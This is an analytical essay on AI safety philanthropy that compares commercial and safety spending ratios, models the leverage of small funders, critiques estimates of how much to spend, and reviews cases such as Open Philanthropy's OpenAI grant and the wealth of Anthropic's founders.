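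The page's estimate for donors, $150–250 million for 2025, also seems too low. Replacing it with the $566 million in Manifund's table raises the safety total to between $1.1 billion and $1.6 billion and lowers the ratio to between about 260 and 370. This ratio is probably the best available for a broad definition of safety spending, but the estimate for the laboratories is a guess, and some of the universities' money may come from the donors and so be counted twice.

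Globaia's *Interactive Artificial Intelligence Observatory* gives a range of 200 to 1,200 for the ratio and notes that it depends on how one counts. Both headline ratios, 400 and 720, fall within this range. The range also includes the ratio of about 1,180 that results from wrongly adding venture investment to capital spending, so it is too wide to rule out a basic counting error.

*The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, an open letter arguing for more alignment funding, puts spending on capabilities at 1,000 times spending on alignment. That ratio is defensible if alignment is defined narrowly. Dividing 2025 capital spending by the $351 million that Coefficient committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding gives about 1,170. The letter's ratio is too high if alignment includes the laboratories' own work, and capital spending is a poor measure of spending on capabilities under either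 definition.

The figure of 10,000 is much harder to defend. At least one claim of that size is 25 to 40 times higher than its own inputs support, since they give a ratio of only 250 to 400. A ratio of 10,000 would mean that total safety funding was about $41 million in 2025, but Coefficient alone committed more than eight times that amount. For 2026 it would mean a total of $73 million, which is less than the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. Dividing the cloud companies' capital spending by that institute's $83 million gives about 8,800, so a figure close to 10,000 is possible only if one government body's budget is counted as all safety funding.

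## Theory: what a funding ratio implies about leverage

A ratio of several hundred commercial dollars to each mission-driven dollar could leave a small funder nearly powerless, make no difference to what it achieves, or even give it unusually large opportunities. The effect depends on how money turns into results, and three simple models give different answers from the same numbers.

Suppose mission-driven funders spend P = $2 billion a year, companies and their investors spend C = $700 billion, and a new donor adds $1 billion to P. These figures are round but close to those for 2026. The ratio C/P falls from 350 to about 233.

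### Diminishing returns

If funders pay for the best projects first, each further dollar buys a little less. A logarithm is a common way to describe this:

effect = k × ln(P) + a constant

Here k measures how strongly the field responds to money. Raising the budget P from $2 billion to $3 billion adds k × ln(3/2), or about 0.41k. Doubling it would add about 0.69k, so the extra $1 billion produces a little under 60% of the gain from doubling. C isn't in the formula, so the gain doesn't depend on how much companies spend.

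Owen Cotton-Barratt, in an article for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that returns are roughly logarithmic in any field with many dissimilar problems, meaning that each doubling of spending produces about the same amount of progress. In medicine, one of his examples, the running total of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly linearly, while spending on finding them has grown exponentially. He notes that other causes may also explain the drug figures, and that the pattern breaks down in very young fields, where returns may be higher than the formula predicts, and in very old ones, where they may be lower.

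This reasoning lies behind the "neglectedness" test in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which uses of money and time do the most good. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, which credits Coefficient Giving with the original version, multiplies three factors:

good done per extra dollar = scale × solvability × neglectedness

- Scale is the good done for each per cent of the problem solved.
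- Solvability is the per cent of the problem solved for each per cent increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the per cent increase in resources from one extra dollar.

Neglectedness is therefore proportional to 1/P. An extra $1 million raises a $2 billion budget by 0.05% and a $20 million budget by 5%. If the two problems are equally large and equally solvable, the million does 100 times as much good when spent on the one with the $20 million budget.

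The neglectedness test counts only money spent on solving the problem. 80,000 Hours usually counts only "direct effort", meaning work by people deliberately trying to solve it. It accounts for helpful work done for other reasons, such as a company making its product more reliable, by lowering the solvability score. A funding ratio of 350 to 1 is therefore no evidence of neglectedness, because halving C would halve the ratio but leave AI safety just as neglected.

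C could still matter through the other two factors. Faster commercial progress might make the problem larger or leave less time to solve it. It might also produce better tools for safety researchers. The logarithmic model leaves these effects out.

### A contest

In a contest, by contrast, what matters is how much each side spends relative to the other. The simplest version makes the funder's chance of winning, or its share of the prize, equal to its share of the money:

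share = P ÷ (P + C)

With the example's numbers, the extra billion raises the share from 2/702 to 3/703, or from 0.285% to 0.427%, an increase of about 0.14 percentage points. If C were only $2 billion, it would raise the share by ten points, from 50% to 60%.

Returns hardly diminish when one side is this small, so the next billion would also add 0.14 points. A small funder struggles in such a contest because every dollar, including the first, has little effect.

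Economists derive this kind of formula from a few assumptions, and *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* (2025) uses two. The first is that spending more always improves a contestant's chance of winning, unless that contestant is already certain to win. The second is that the contest can be split into stages, so that a contestant's chance equals the chance that someone in its group wins, multiplied by its chance within the group. Together these imply that each contestant's chance is its own score divided by the sum of all contestants' scores, where the score rises with spending but need not equal the number of dollars spent.

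That allows very different results. *Optimal tie-breaking rules* (2023) gives the widely used Tullock formula, which raises each side's spending to a power r. Extra money counts for less and less when r is low, while the bigger spender nearly always wins when r is high. *Dividing the Spoils* (2026) describes a version in which one side's effort counts for more than the other's.

| Contest rule | Share before | Share after | Gain in percentage points |
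|---|---|---|---|
| Every dollar counts equally (r = 1) | 0.285% | 0.427% | 0.14 |
| Extra money counts for less (r = 0.5) | 5.07% | 6.14% | 1.07 |
| The bigger spender has a greater advantage (r = 2) | 0.0008% | 0.0018% | 0.001 |
| Each mission-driven dollar counts ten times (r = 1) | 2.78% | 4.11% | 1.33 |

The gain varies more than a thousandfold even when the sums stay the same. Anyone using a contest model to show that small funders are weak therefore needs evidence of how the contest works as well as the funding ratio.

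The choice of C matters just as much, and C should include only what rivals spend on the same contest. In the 2026 midterms, Public First's $63 million was 54% of the two AI networks' combined spending, and another $10 million would have raised its share to 57%. Using $700 billion of AI investment as C would put the gain from the same $10 million at about 0.001 percentage points, which is misleading because that investment was not spending on the midterms.

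### Redirection

A funder can also try to change how commercial companies spend their money. Suppose a $10 million project persuades the four cloud companies to move 0.1% of their planned $730 billion of capital spending into safety work. That is $730 million, or 73 times the project's cost. In this model a larger C helps the small funder, because 0.1% of a larger budget is more money.

The project might fail, however, so the expected result is smaller:

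expected dollars moved per dollar spent = p × s × C ÷ cost

Here p is the chance of success and s is the share of spending that would move. At a 10% chance of success, the project moves 7.3 times its cost on average. At 1%, it moves 0.73 times its cost, and it breaks even at about 1.4%. Nobody can reliably tell a 1% chance of changing an industry from a 5% chance before trying, so the figure of 73 alone is little help in judging whether the project is a good idea.

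EA Crux Project's *Planning for Frontier Lab Scaling* leaves p out of its leverage calculation. It advises philanthropists to "fund leverage, not volume", and gives campaigns for mandatory safety spending a leverage ratio of over 1,000. It reasons that a campaign costing $2–5 million a year could lead to a rule that makes companies spend 5% of $200 billion, or $10 billion, on safety. The ratio is not discounted for the chance that no such rule passes.

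A dollar moved to safety from another use is also worth less than a new one if its previous use was valuable, and worth nothing if the company only relabels existing work. A campaign can backfire too. If it has a 5% chance of moving money towards safety and a 4% chance of moving the same amount away from it, its expected effect is the same as that of a campaign with a 1% chance of success and no risk of backfiring.

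Regulation can shift private money toward AI safety without equal public spending. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models an AI provider that sells access to other companies, which bear some of the costs when the AI is unsafe. In the model, audits and fines make the provider invest more in safety without additional public funds, but they lower the profits from adopting AI and may slow its adoption. Subsidies raise both safety investment and profits, but the regulator pays for them.

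Redirecting computing power to safety research within one laboratory could greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that at first gives 50% of its computing power to making AI more capable, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. A regulator then moves some of the customers' share to safety, moving more early on than later. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the period of rapid progress. In the model, this lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower.

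These probabilities come from assumptions about how dangerous AI is and how well safety research works, and Gan presents them as a conditional scenario, not an estimate. The model also assumes the regulator's power. For a small funder hoping to bring about such a change, the main uncertainty is whether it can get a regulator or laboratory to act.

### Which model fits which work

The table below shows what happens in each model if C doubles while P and the funder's extra money stay the same.

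| Model | Result in the example | Result if C doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | 0.41k | 0.41k |
| Contest, every dollar equal | 0.14 points | 0.07 points |
| Redirection, if the $10 million project succeeds | $730 million moved | $1.46 billion moved |

Published research fits the logarithmic model best. Once a team publishes a method for detecting deception in AI models, anyone can use it, and company spending on data centres doesn't make it less valid. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that exploratory safety research has high upfront costs and benefits many people who don't pay for it, so markets probably supply too little of it. That is the usual argument for public research grants. A large C may make a result more valuable, because companies can apply it to more systems. The fit is worse for research that requires access to the largest models, and for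 results that companies have no reason to adopt.

Rival products fit the contest model. A nonprofit that builds a general chatbot competes for the same users as ChatGPT, against a company that can spend far more on computing and marketing. A specialised reasoning tool faces a smaller C. For example, a tool that helps forecasters weigh evidence competes with other forecasting tools, at least until a general product does the job well enough.

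Standards can redirect money. If companies must test their models in a certain way before selling to a government, a small group that designs a good test may change what much larger teams work on. Voluntary standards are less likely to do this.

Analyzing advocacy requires both the redirection model, which gives the amount at stake, and a contest model, which gives the chance of winning it. Suppose the $10 million project is a campaign for a rule, and opponents spend $30 million against it. In the simplest contest model, the campaign has a 25% chance of success, so it moves about 18 times its cost on average. But a rule that costs companies $730 million gives them a strong reason to resist. If they spent the full $730 million opposing it, the campaign's chance would fall to about 1.4%, and it would move slightly less than its own cost on average. Companies would probably spend much less than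 that, partly because each would prefer the others to pay. Still, a large C raises the stakes of a campaign, and companies can use some of that money to oppose it.

### Jones's model of how much to spend

None of these models shows how large P should be. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) addresses that question with the tools governments use for road safety and pollution. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth about $100,000 per person, more than the country's yearly output per person of about $85,000.

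The model has one typical person, who divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk that AI kills everyone. The person cares only about their own life, and future generations count for nothing. At the best level of spending, the last dollar spent on reducing risk is worth exactly as much as the last dollar of consumption. This gives the formula

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v

where s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, η is the percentage fall in risk from 1% more spending, δ is the risk, and v is the value of remaining life in years of consumption. With cautious values of 0.01, 1% and 180, the answer is about 1.8% of GDP.

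The full model replaces the fixed η with a curve. Part of the risk can never be removed, and each additional dollar of spending removes less of the rest. At baseline, the risk is 1% and arrives after ten years. Half of it is removable, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Jones then changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP each year |
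|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

He also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, and 65.1% of the runs justified spending at least 1%. In 33.1% of runs the best amount was zero, mainly because the risk was low and money did little to reduce it.

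The baseline result does not seem to fit the paper's own figures. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP, or $134,000 per person. This spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. Jones values removing all the removable risk at only 60% of one year's GDP.

The likely cause is a mismatch of units. The model counts ten years of spending when it calculates the fall in risk, but weighs that spending against the value of life measured in single years of consumption. With consistent units, the best amount to spend at baseline is zero, and spending becomes worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4%. At a risk of 5% the best amount is about 8% of GDP a year, and at 10% it returns to 15.8%.

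So the model can still support very large budgets, but only for people who think the risk is several times the 1% baseline. Many AI researchers do, according to a survey Jones cites in which the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. In the abstract of the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones repeats the conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most of the cases considered.

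The result also depends on the shape of the curve relating spending to risk. The quick formula assumes that 1% more spending always cuts the risk by at least 0.01%, even when spending is tiny, so the first few billion dollars are extremely valuable, as in the logarithmic model. In the full model, the first dollar achieves only slightly more than the next. With the same 1% risk, the quick formula, corrected for ten years of spending, gives a spending level of about 0.18% of GDP, or roughly $50 billion a year in the United States, while the full model gives zero.

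The model doesn't include commercial spending. The paper connects the two only at the end, in a discussion of whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research. A 1% tax on the four cloud companies' capital spending would raise about $7 billion if they didn't cut that spending in response. This is roughly four times what the thirteen safety funders expect to give in 2026.

### "Underfunded by three orders of magnitude"

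Some advocates divide the ideal budget in such models by actual spending. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) takes Jones's results to mean that the United States should spend $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year. An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten. The post puts global AI safety spending in 2024 at just over $100 million and concludes that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much. A column in the Indian newspaper DT Next makes a similar comparison and puts actual spending at 0.03% of what Jones said could be justified.

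The spending figure in the post is too low, since Coefficient Giving alone committed $168 million in 2024. The same targets are about 500 to 2,700 times the $566 million that the thirteen funders gave in 2025, and about 160 to 800 times the $1.85 billion expected for 2026. The $50 billion from the corrected quick formula is only 27 times the 2026 figure. AI safety could still be badly underfunded, but the evidence doesn't support an estimate as precise as "three orders of magnitude".

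*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, reaches a similar conclusion using a different model. It finds that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk from AI, even using AI researcher Yann LeCun's very low estimates of that risk. It calls the present underinvestment "colossal". But its calculation compares a risky future with one in which a good outcome is certain. The 10% is therefore the most that a complete solution would be worth, and no such solution is available.

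*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that this kind of work assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without considering whether it would have any reason to. If it might gain more from trade or cooperation than from harming people, the risk would be lower. The objection does not apply to other causes of the risk, such as people using AI to make a biological weapon, which Jones also includes.

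A commenter on Impatient_Longtermist's post objected that charities recommended by GiveWell save a life for about $5,000, roughly 1/2,000 of the $10 million per life in Jones's model. Impatient_Longtermist replied that the argument was for policymakers, who already use the $10 million figure and mainly consider their own citizens.

Both have a point, because $10 million is the most a government would pay to prevent a death, while $5,000 is what preventing one costs. A donor choosing between causes needs the cost per life saved for AI safety. In Jones's baseline, spending a year of American GDP, about $29 trillion, lowers the risk to the world's 8 billion people by a quarter of a percentage point. That averages roughly $1.5 million per life saved, far more than with bed nets. But the baseline is a guess about enormous sums, so it is weak evidence about the next $10 million, which could go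 to a much better project than the average one.

### Why others neglect a problem

Even if the ideal budget were known, a gap between it and actual spending wouldn't prove that the next dollar does much good. *Neglectedness is not enough* notes that people may neglect a problem because it is irrelevant or impossible to solve, and that it is hard to tell which without studying it. 80,000 Hours agrees, and says neglect is a good sign only when other people have bad reasons for it. Its example is ageing, which causes a large share of the world's ill health but attracts little direct research, partly because many scientists think it is too hard.

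Published AI safety research may be neglected for at least one reason other than lack of promise. A company that pays for a safety method bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, so it will spend too little even on work that would succeed. This explains why a solvable problem might lack money, but it doesn't show that any particular part of AI safety is solvable. Neglect is also weaker evidence that a project is a good opportunity for a donor when well-informed funders have already considered it and turned it down.

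In very small fields, the set-up costs of starting work on a new cause can limit what extra money achieves. For this reason, Šimčikas (2020), in *A cause can be too neglected*, came to see the neglect of issues such as baitfish welfare as a disadvantage as well as an advantage. In an extreme case, doubling the world's spending on a new vaccine from $1 million to $2 million would achieve almost nothing if developing and delivering it cost billions, unless the early work attracted more money.

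80,000 Hours replies that diminishing returns are the norm, and that increasing returns are more likely within a single organisation than across a whole problem. Early work can also show whether a problem is worth more money. AI safety as a whole has over a thousand workers and is well past the stage of set-up costs. Reasoning tools may not be, since they receive somewhere between $1 million and $26 million a year in grants. A funder of these tools might achieve more by paying for one team until it has a working product than by splitting the same money among ten.

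*Neglectedness is overrated* suggests, as a speculative rule of thumb, that neglect is an advantage for charitable donations but a disadvantage in politics, where change often speeds up as more people join. In the redirection model, having more allies raises p. The hundredth dollar spent on advocacy for AI rules might therefore achieve more than the first.

### People and pay

Funding is useful only if there are people to do the work. AI safety funding has probably grown faster than the field's workforce. Giving is expected to more than triple in 2026, while technical staff have lately grown by perhaps 21–26% a year. A field that has reached its absorptive capacity can still accept more money, but it will use the extra less well.

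A simple way to include this is to make output proportional to the square root of the product of money and people. If the number of people stays the same, raising P from $2 billion to $3 billion multiplies output by about 1.22 instead of 1.5. In the logarithmic model, the extra billion then adds about 0.20k, half the original 0.41k. If the workforce also grows by 25%, the total gain is about 0.31k. These numbers depend on the assumption that money and people have equal weight.

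In October 2025 Coefficient Giving said that AI safety was still underfunded relative to the risks and that "adding funding to known opportunities is still very impactful". It has more experience of these grants than anyone else, though a funder is likely to rate its own field highly. A year later it said that staff time was the main limit on its giving more. If so, the field is partly short of people who can assess grants, and a donor who trusts Coefficient's judgement could fund projects it has already approved.

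Money can also raise absorptive capacity by paying for training and for computing time that lets an existing team run larger experiments. But training may take several years to produce an experienced researcher, and hiring quickly can lower the quality of the work. The same $1 billion would probably achieve more if a funder promised it early and paid it out over five years than if it had to be spent in one year.

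C directly affects safety research mainly through pay. Companies and nonprofits hire from the same small group of people, and EA Crux Project estimates that industry pays top researchers three to ten times as much as universities do. $1 billion pays for 2,000 researchers for a year at $500,000 each, but only 500 at $2 million each.

High pay doesn't by itself weaken the logarithmic argument for giving more. If every safety researcher cost four times as much, the field could afford a quarter as many, but increasing its budget by half would still increase that number by half, so the gain would remain 0.41k. The gain shrinks if the new money drives up pay. If the extra billion raised salaries by 20%, the number of researchers would grow by only 25%, and the gain would fall to about 0.22k.

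Some researchers accept lower pay because they believe in the work, or because they want to publish freely and stay independent of the companies they study. This lets a nonprofit hire more researchers on the same budget, but the number of people willing to accept less is limited. A funder can also avoid the highest salaries by supporting students, policy specialists or researchers in countries where pay is lower, although these people can't always replace someone who has trained the largest models.

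## Recorded cases: what small sums have moved, and how AI wealth returns as grants

Two funders of new AI safety organisations report that the groups they helped later raised large sums, but these reports show little about the funders' effect without evidence of what the groups would have raised anyway. Far more money is held in shares of AI laboratories. Anthropic's founders and employees and the OpenAI Foundation have about $311 billion that may go to charity. Under a 2026 model, AI safety would receive $6.8 billion of it a year from 2028. If the owners give as slowly as most rich people do, AI safety will receive far less.

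### Follow-on funding

Halcyon Futures reports $500 million of follow-on funding, which according to Manifund went to 30 organisations and companies, or about $17 million each. An earlier profile of Halcyon's founder on Founder Lodge, a site that lists investment deals, put the total at over $300 million for more than 20 organisations, or about $15 million each. Calculating a multiple also requires knowing how much Halcyon spent. On the Manifund figures, follow-on funding would be about 17 times Halcyon's spending if it spent an average of $1 million on each organisation, and less than 6 times if it spent $3 million.

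BlueDot Impact's *Incubator Week* describes a five-day programme for people considering founding an AI safety organisation together. Its 50 past participants have raised over $10 million from outside funders. BlueDot gives up to $200,000 to each team whose pitch it likes. If they all came in pairs and every pair received the maximum, BlueDot gave $5 million, and the outside funding was more than twice that. If only five pairs received grants, each at the maximum, BlueDot gave $1 million and the outside funding was more than ten times that, though teams that BlueDot turned down may have raised some of it.

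Both programmes choose founders who seem likely to succeed, and later funders look for the same qualities. A programme that chose well and then gave no useful help would still have an impressive multiple. Several programmes can also claim the same money. If a founder takes a training course, attends an incubator, receives a seed grant and later raises $5 million, all three programmes may count the $5 million.

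Some follow-on money also comes from other safety funders. BlueDot offers to introduce teams to Coefficient Giving, one of BlueDot's own funders. If Coefficient then gives a team $1 million, BlueDot can report that as external funding, but AI safety as a whole gains no new money if Coefficient would otherwise have funded another safety group. Venture capital for Halcyon's companies is better evidence of new money, because most of those investors would probably otherwise have bought shares in companies that do no safety work.

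To measure leverage, a funder needs a comparison group of similar teams that it didn't support. Suppose an incubator spends $2 million on 20 teams, which later raise $10 million, while 20 teams it narrowly rejected raise $7 million. The raw multiple is 5, but the incubator added only $3 million, so the corrected multiple is 1.5. If $1 million of that $3 million would otherwise have gone to other safety groups, the multiple falls to 1.

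A lottery among applicants of about equal merit would give the fairest comparison of funded and unfunded projects, but existing grant rounds could give a rougher one. Grantmaking.ai, a programme housed at Manifund, gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants in 2026, and its reviewers had endorsed 91. If all 33 winners were among those 91, the other 58 endorsed projects received nothing, and someone could check in two years how much each group had raised. A comparison among 50 people would be much less reliable, because one $8 million fundraising round could account for most of a $10 million total.

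Matching offers are somewhat clearer, because the funder states in advance how much others must give. SFF has announced a prize of $5–20 million for security inspections between AI laboratories. Jaan Tallinn will give at least $5 million, and up to another $5 million at a rate of one dollar for every two from other funders. The match could attract $10 million, though some of those funders might have supported the prize without it.

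Tallinn also offered Lightcone Commons $10 million on condition that others gave $10 million. But the list of funders published at its launch already included over $14 million from others, so the condition may not have changed what anyone gave.

### Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board

Open Philanthropy (2017), which later became Coefficient Giving, recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, at $10 million a year. Under the agreement, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance with one other board member. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money.

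Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to encourage research on alignment and future policy problems. Open Philanthropy also hoped to get to know leading researchers and to make safety work more respectable. It thought that if AI capable of transforming society arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that worked only on reducing risk. OpenAI did become very important, but that doesn't show the board seat changed what the company did.

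The grant gave Open Philanthropy no shares, so its return was influence, and the evidence for that influence comes mostly from the recollections of people who supported the grant. One of them says Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them, but adds that it is hard to establish what one board member changed.

A small change at OpenAI could have justified the grant's cost. OpenAI raised $132 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and moving 0.1% of that into safety would redirect $132 million, more than four times the grant. But if the grant also sped up OpenAI's work on more capable models, it could have done more harm than good.

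Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was about 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged. *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017) argued that the sum mattered so little to OpenAI that it must have wanted Open Philanthropy's endorsement instead. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, so later donors might take it as a sign that OpenAI was good for safety.

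Readers replied that OpenAI already had famous founders and plenty of talent, so it hardly needed an endorsement. Others pointed out that the $1 billion was only a pledge, so $30 million might have been a meaningful sum. Hoffman answered that in that case the grant had enlarged an organisation whose work he believed increased the risk from AI.

A defender who reviewed messages from the time and spoke to Karnofsky thought OpenAI would almost certainly have started without the grant. The defender thought it would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so would have created its for-profit company and raised its next round before 2019, though its first donors might instead have given more.

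A critic compared advanced AI research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has perhaps a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. With those numbers, a $30 million grant gives a laboratory with no other money a 26% chance of at least one breakthrough. It adds about 13 percentage points for a laboratory that can already afford 70 draws, and almost nothing for one that can afford 1,000. The grant's effect on the race would therefore depend on how much of the pledged $1 billion OpenAI could actually use. The grant's defender rejected the comparison because investors had funded another research laboratory on the basis of much smaller successes.

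Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These relationships probably improved Karnofsky's access to OpenAI, but they made it harder for outsiders to trust Open Philanthropy's judgement of it. Dario and Daniela Amodei later helped found Anthropic.

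### Early shares in Anthropic

Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz bought shares in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Macroscopic, the Swiss nonprofit, invested in the first two rounds. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX bought $500 million of non-voting shares in the second round.

Unlike the OpenAI grant, these purchases gave donors shares they might later sell at a large profit. Anthropic has raised more than $130 billion from about 300 investors, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). FTX's shares became assets of a bankrupt company, so any gain went to its creditors rather than to grants.

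Tallinn describes his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. The gains are hard to see in grant records so far because his giving through SFF has hardly grown. In an earlier discussion, he said that his giving depended on cryptocurrency prices and on how easily he could turn assets into cash, and that SFF's public list left out about half of it.

The investors seem to have gained little formal control. Tallinn thinks Anthropic's founders didn't want venture investors' interest in profit to heavily influence their early strategy. If he is right, donors like him may have influenced Anthropic mainly by giving the founders more freedom from commercial pressure. That freedom would have shrunk as Anthropic raised much larger sums from other investors.

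Critics argue that starting Anthropic as a competitor to OpenAI sped up the race so much that no later safety work could make up for it. They add that support from well-known safety donors helped Anthropic gain the AI safety community's trust. Tallinn replies that the company would have raised the same money from venture firms, perhaps at a better price. He also says that his donations grow with his wealth, and that safety work needs them most if AI progresses quickly. Other defenders say that if people who worry about AI risk refuse to work on advanced models, people who worry less will build them.

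Tallinn accepts that the criticism is partly fair, and he isn't certain whether the safety work his money supported has outweighed the extra competition. He also thinks having investors known for their concern about safety may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff.

If venture firms would have invested anyway, Tallinn's money had little effect on Anthropic's speed or its safety research, and mainly changed who owned the shares. If $10 million of shares grew to $1 billion, a venture fund would probably give little of the gain to AI safety, while a committed donor might give most of it.

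An endorsement is harder to replace than money. Wei Dai, a writer on AI risk, said he turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic partly to avoid signalling approval of its plans and partly because owning shares might bias his judgement.

### Pledges and share sales

All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. One estimate valued these pledges at $37.8 billion, or $5.4 billion each. Estimates of how much the company's employees may give range from about $11 billion to $60 billion.

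The founders' pledges aren't legally binding, and smaller pledges to AI safety have gone unfulfilled before. Manifund notes that the Navigation Fund, Jed McCaleb's foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but that the money doesn't seem to have arrived.

The OpenAI Foundation already owns its stake, so it doesn't depend on anyone keeping a pledge. But it would have to sell shares, borrow against them or receive other income to make grants on the scale its wealth suggests.

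In September 2026 both companies were still private but planned to list their shares on the stock market. Founders, employees and early investors usually have to wait several months after a listing to sell. One observer of AI safety funding expected Anthropic to list around December 2026 and its shareholders to be able to sell by June 2027.

### From $311 billion to $6.8 billion a year

PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, estimates how much of this wealth could reach AI safety. The model, which he published in July 2026, is a scenario rather than a forecast. It starts with $310.7 billion of gross assets and reduces this sum in four steps:

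- Liquidity is the share of the assets that the owners can sell.
- The legal vehicle is the foundation or fund that holds the money until someone grants it.
- The payout rate is the share of the money that the owners give away each year.
- The choice of cause determines how much goes to AI safety in a strict sense, rather than to health, science or other work on AI.

A donor's choice of legal vehicle affects how soon the money is granted. Many wealthy Americans use donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that give the donor an immediate tax deduction but can make grants much later. Unlike private foundations, these funds have no minimum yearly payout. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* criticises wealth advisers for marketing the funds to Anthropic employees as a place to keep money for as long as they like.

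| Source | Gross assets ($bn) | Strict AI safety, each year from 2028 ($bn) | Yearly safety funding as a share of assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 221.5 | 3.17 | 1.4% |
| Anthropic's founders | 78.3 | 3.68 | 4.7% |
| Anthropic's employees | 10.9 | not counted | – |
| **Total** | **310.7** | **6.84** | **2.2%** |

The yearly sums differ from their total by $0.01 billion because of rounding. The founders have about a third as much wealth as the OpenAI Foundation but provide more of the safety money, because the model projects that a much larger share of their wealth will reach AI safety each year.

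The founders' $78.3 billion can illustrate the steps, with example rates chosen to give a result close to the model's. If they sold three-quarters of their shares, they would have $58.7 billion in proceeds. Putting nine-tenths of that into charitable vehicles would give those vehicles $52.9 billion. A 10% payout would then provide $5.3 billion a year, and if 70% of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $3.7 billion a year.

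The estimate multiplies the steps together, so halving any one halves the result. The next table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row. The founders' base payout rate of 10% is again an assumption.

| Change | Strict AI safety funding each year ($bn) |
|---|---|
| None | 6.84 |
| Anthropic's founders own one percentage point more of the company | 7.17 |
| Employees have $60 billion to give, not $10.9 billion | 6.84 |
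| Both companies lose half their value | 3.42 |
| The OpenAI Foundation gives AI safety $250 million a year | 3.93 |
| Anthropic's founders give away 1.2% a year, not 10% | 3.61 |
| Both of the previous two changes | 0.69 |

The larger employee pool raises gross assets to $359.8 billion but doesn't change the model's main yearly result, which excludes employees and so is probably too low. Another commentator's quick guesses are that about 7% of Anthropic's value will eventually go to useful safety work, and that more of it will come from employees than from founders.

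The assumption about the OpenAI Foundation seems too high, at least for the near future. The expected $3.17 billion a year for strict AI safety is more than three times what the foundation approved for all causes in eight months of 2026. The $250 million in the table is Manifund's estimate of the foundation's safety giving that year.

### Critics of the coming "wave"

The model builds on an essay by Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe. She estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees have about $370 billion to give, enough for $37 billion to $100 billion of new giving a year across all causes. The lower figure is based on them giving away 10% of their assets a year.

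Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) calls this rate unrealistic. It cites Nick Allardice of the charity GiveDirectly, who says very rich people usually give about 1.2% of their assets a year. At that rate, $370 billion would provide only $4.4 billion a year. It also quotes the journalist Michael Kavate, who found almost no major billionaires besides MacKenzie Scott and Chuck Feeney who have consistently given 10% or more.

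Anthropic's founders may be exceptions, since they have made unusually large pledges and some of them have worried about AI risk for years. But a pledge to give away 80% of a fortune would take 67 years to fulfil at 1.2% of the original sum a year, even if the fortune didn't grow.

PierreChuzeville also exaggerates in his comparisons with present funding. He puts AI safety funding at $0.22 billion in 2025, which makes $6.84 billion a 31-fold increase, but it is a 12-fold increase over the $0.566 billion in Manifund's table. One percentage point of founder ownership adds about $326 million a year, which he describes as more than the whole field receives today, but that is about 58% of Manifund's total.

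In the model, AI safety also could not absorb the money quickly. The field could spend only $0.92 billion well in 2028, and the backlog would reach about $20 billion by the end of 2032. It could use the full $6.84 billion from 2033 if its capacity grew by about 49% a year, roughly twice the recent growth rate of technical staff. At 25% a year, it would not reach that level until 2037.

However, safety groups will probably receive about $1 billion in 2026, slightly more than the model allows for 2028. If they can use this money well and their capacity then grows by 49% a year, they could use $6.84 billion by about 2031. Coefficient Giving is trying to bring that date forward by encouraging grantees to plan for larger computing budgets and higher salaries.

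### Paying critics with the industry's money

A safety researcher whose salary depends on AI shares has a reason to avoid criticism that might lower the share price. The effect on any one person may be small, because a research report rarely moves a share price. The donors' own views may matter more. Some critics expect Anthropic's shareholders to fund uncontroversial technical research but not campaigns to pause AI development. If these critics are right, AI safety could receive much more money while the work that AI companies like least stayed underfunded.

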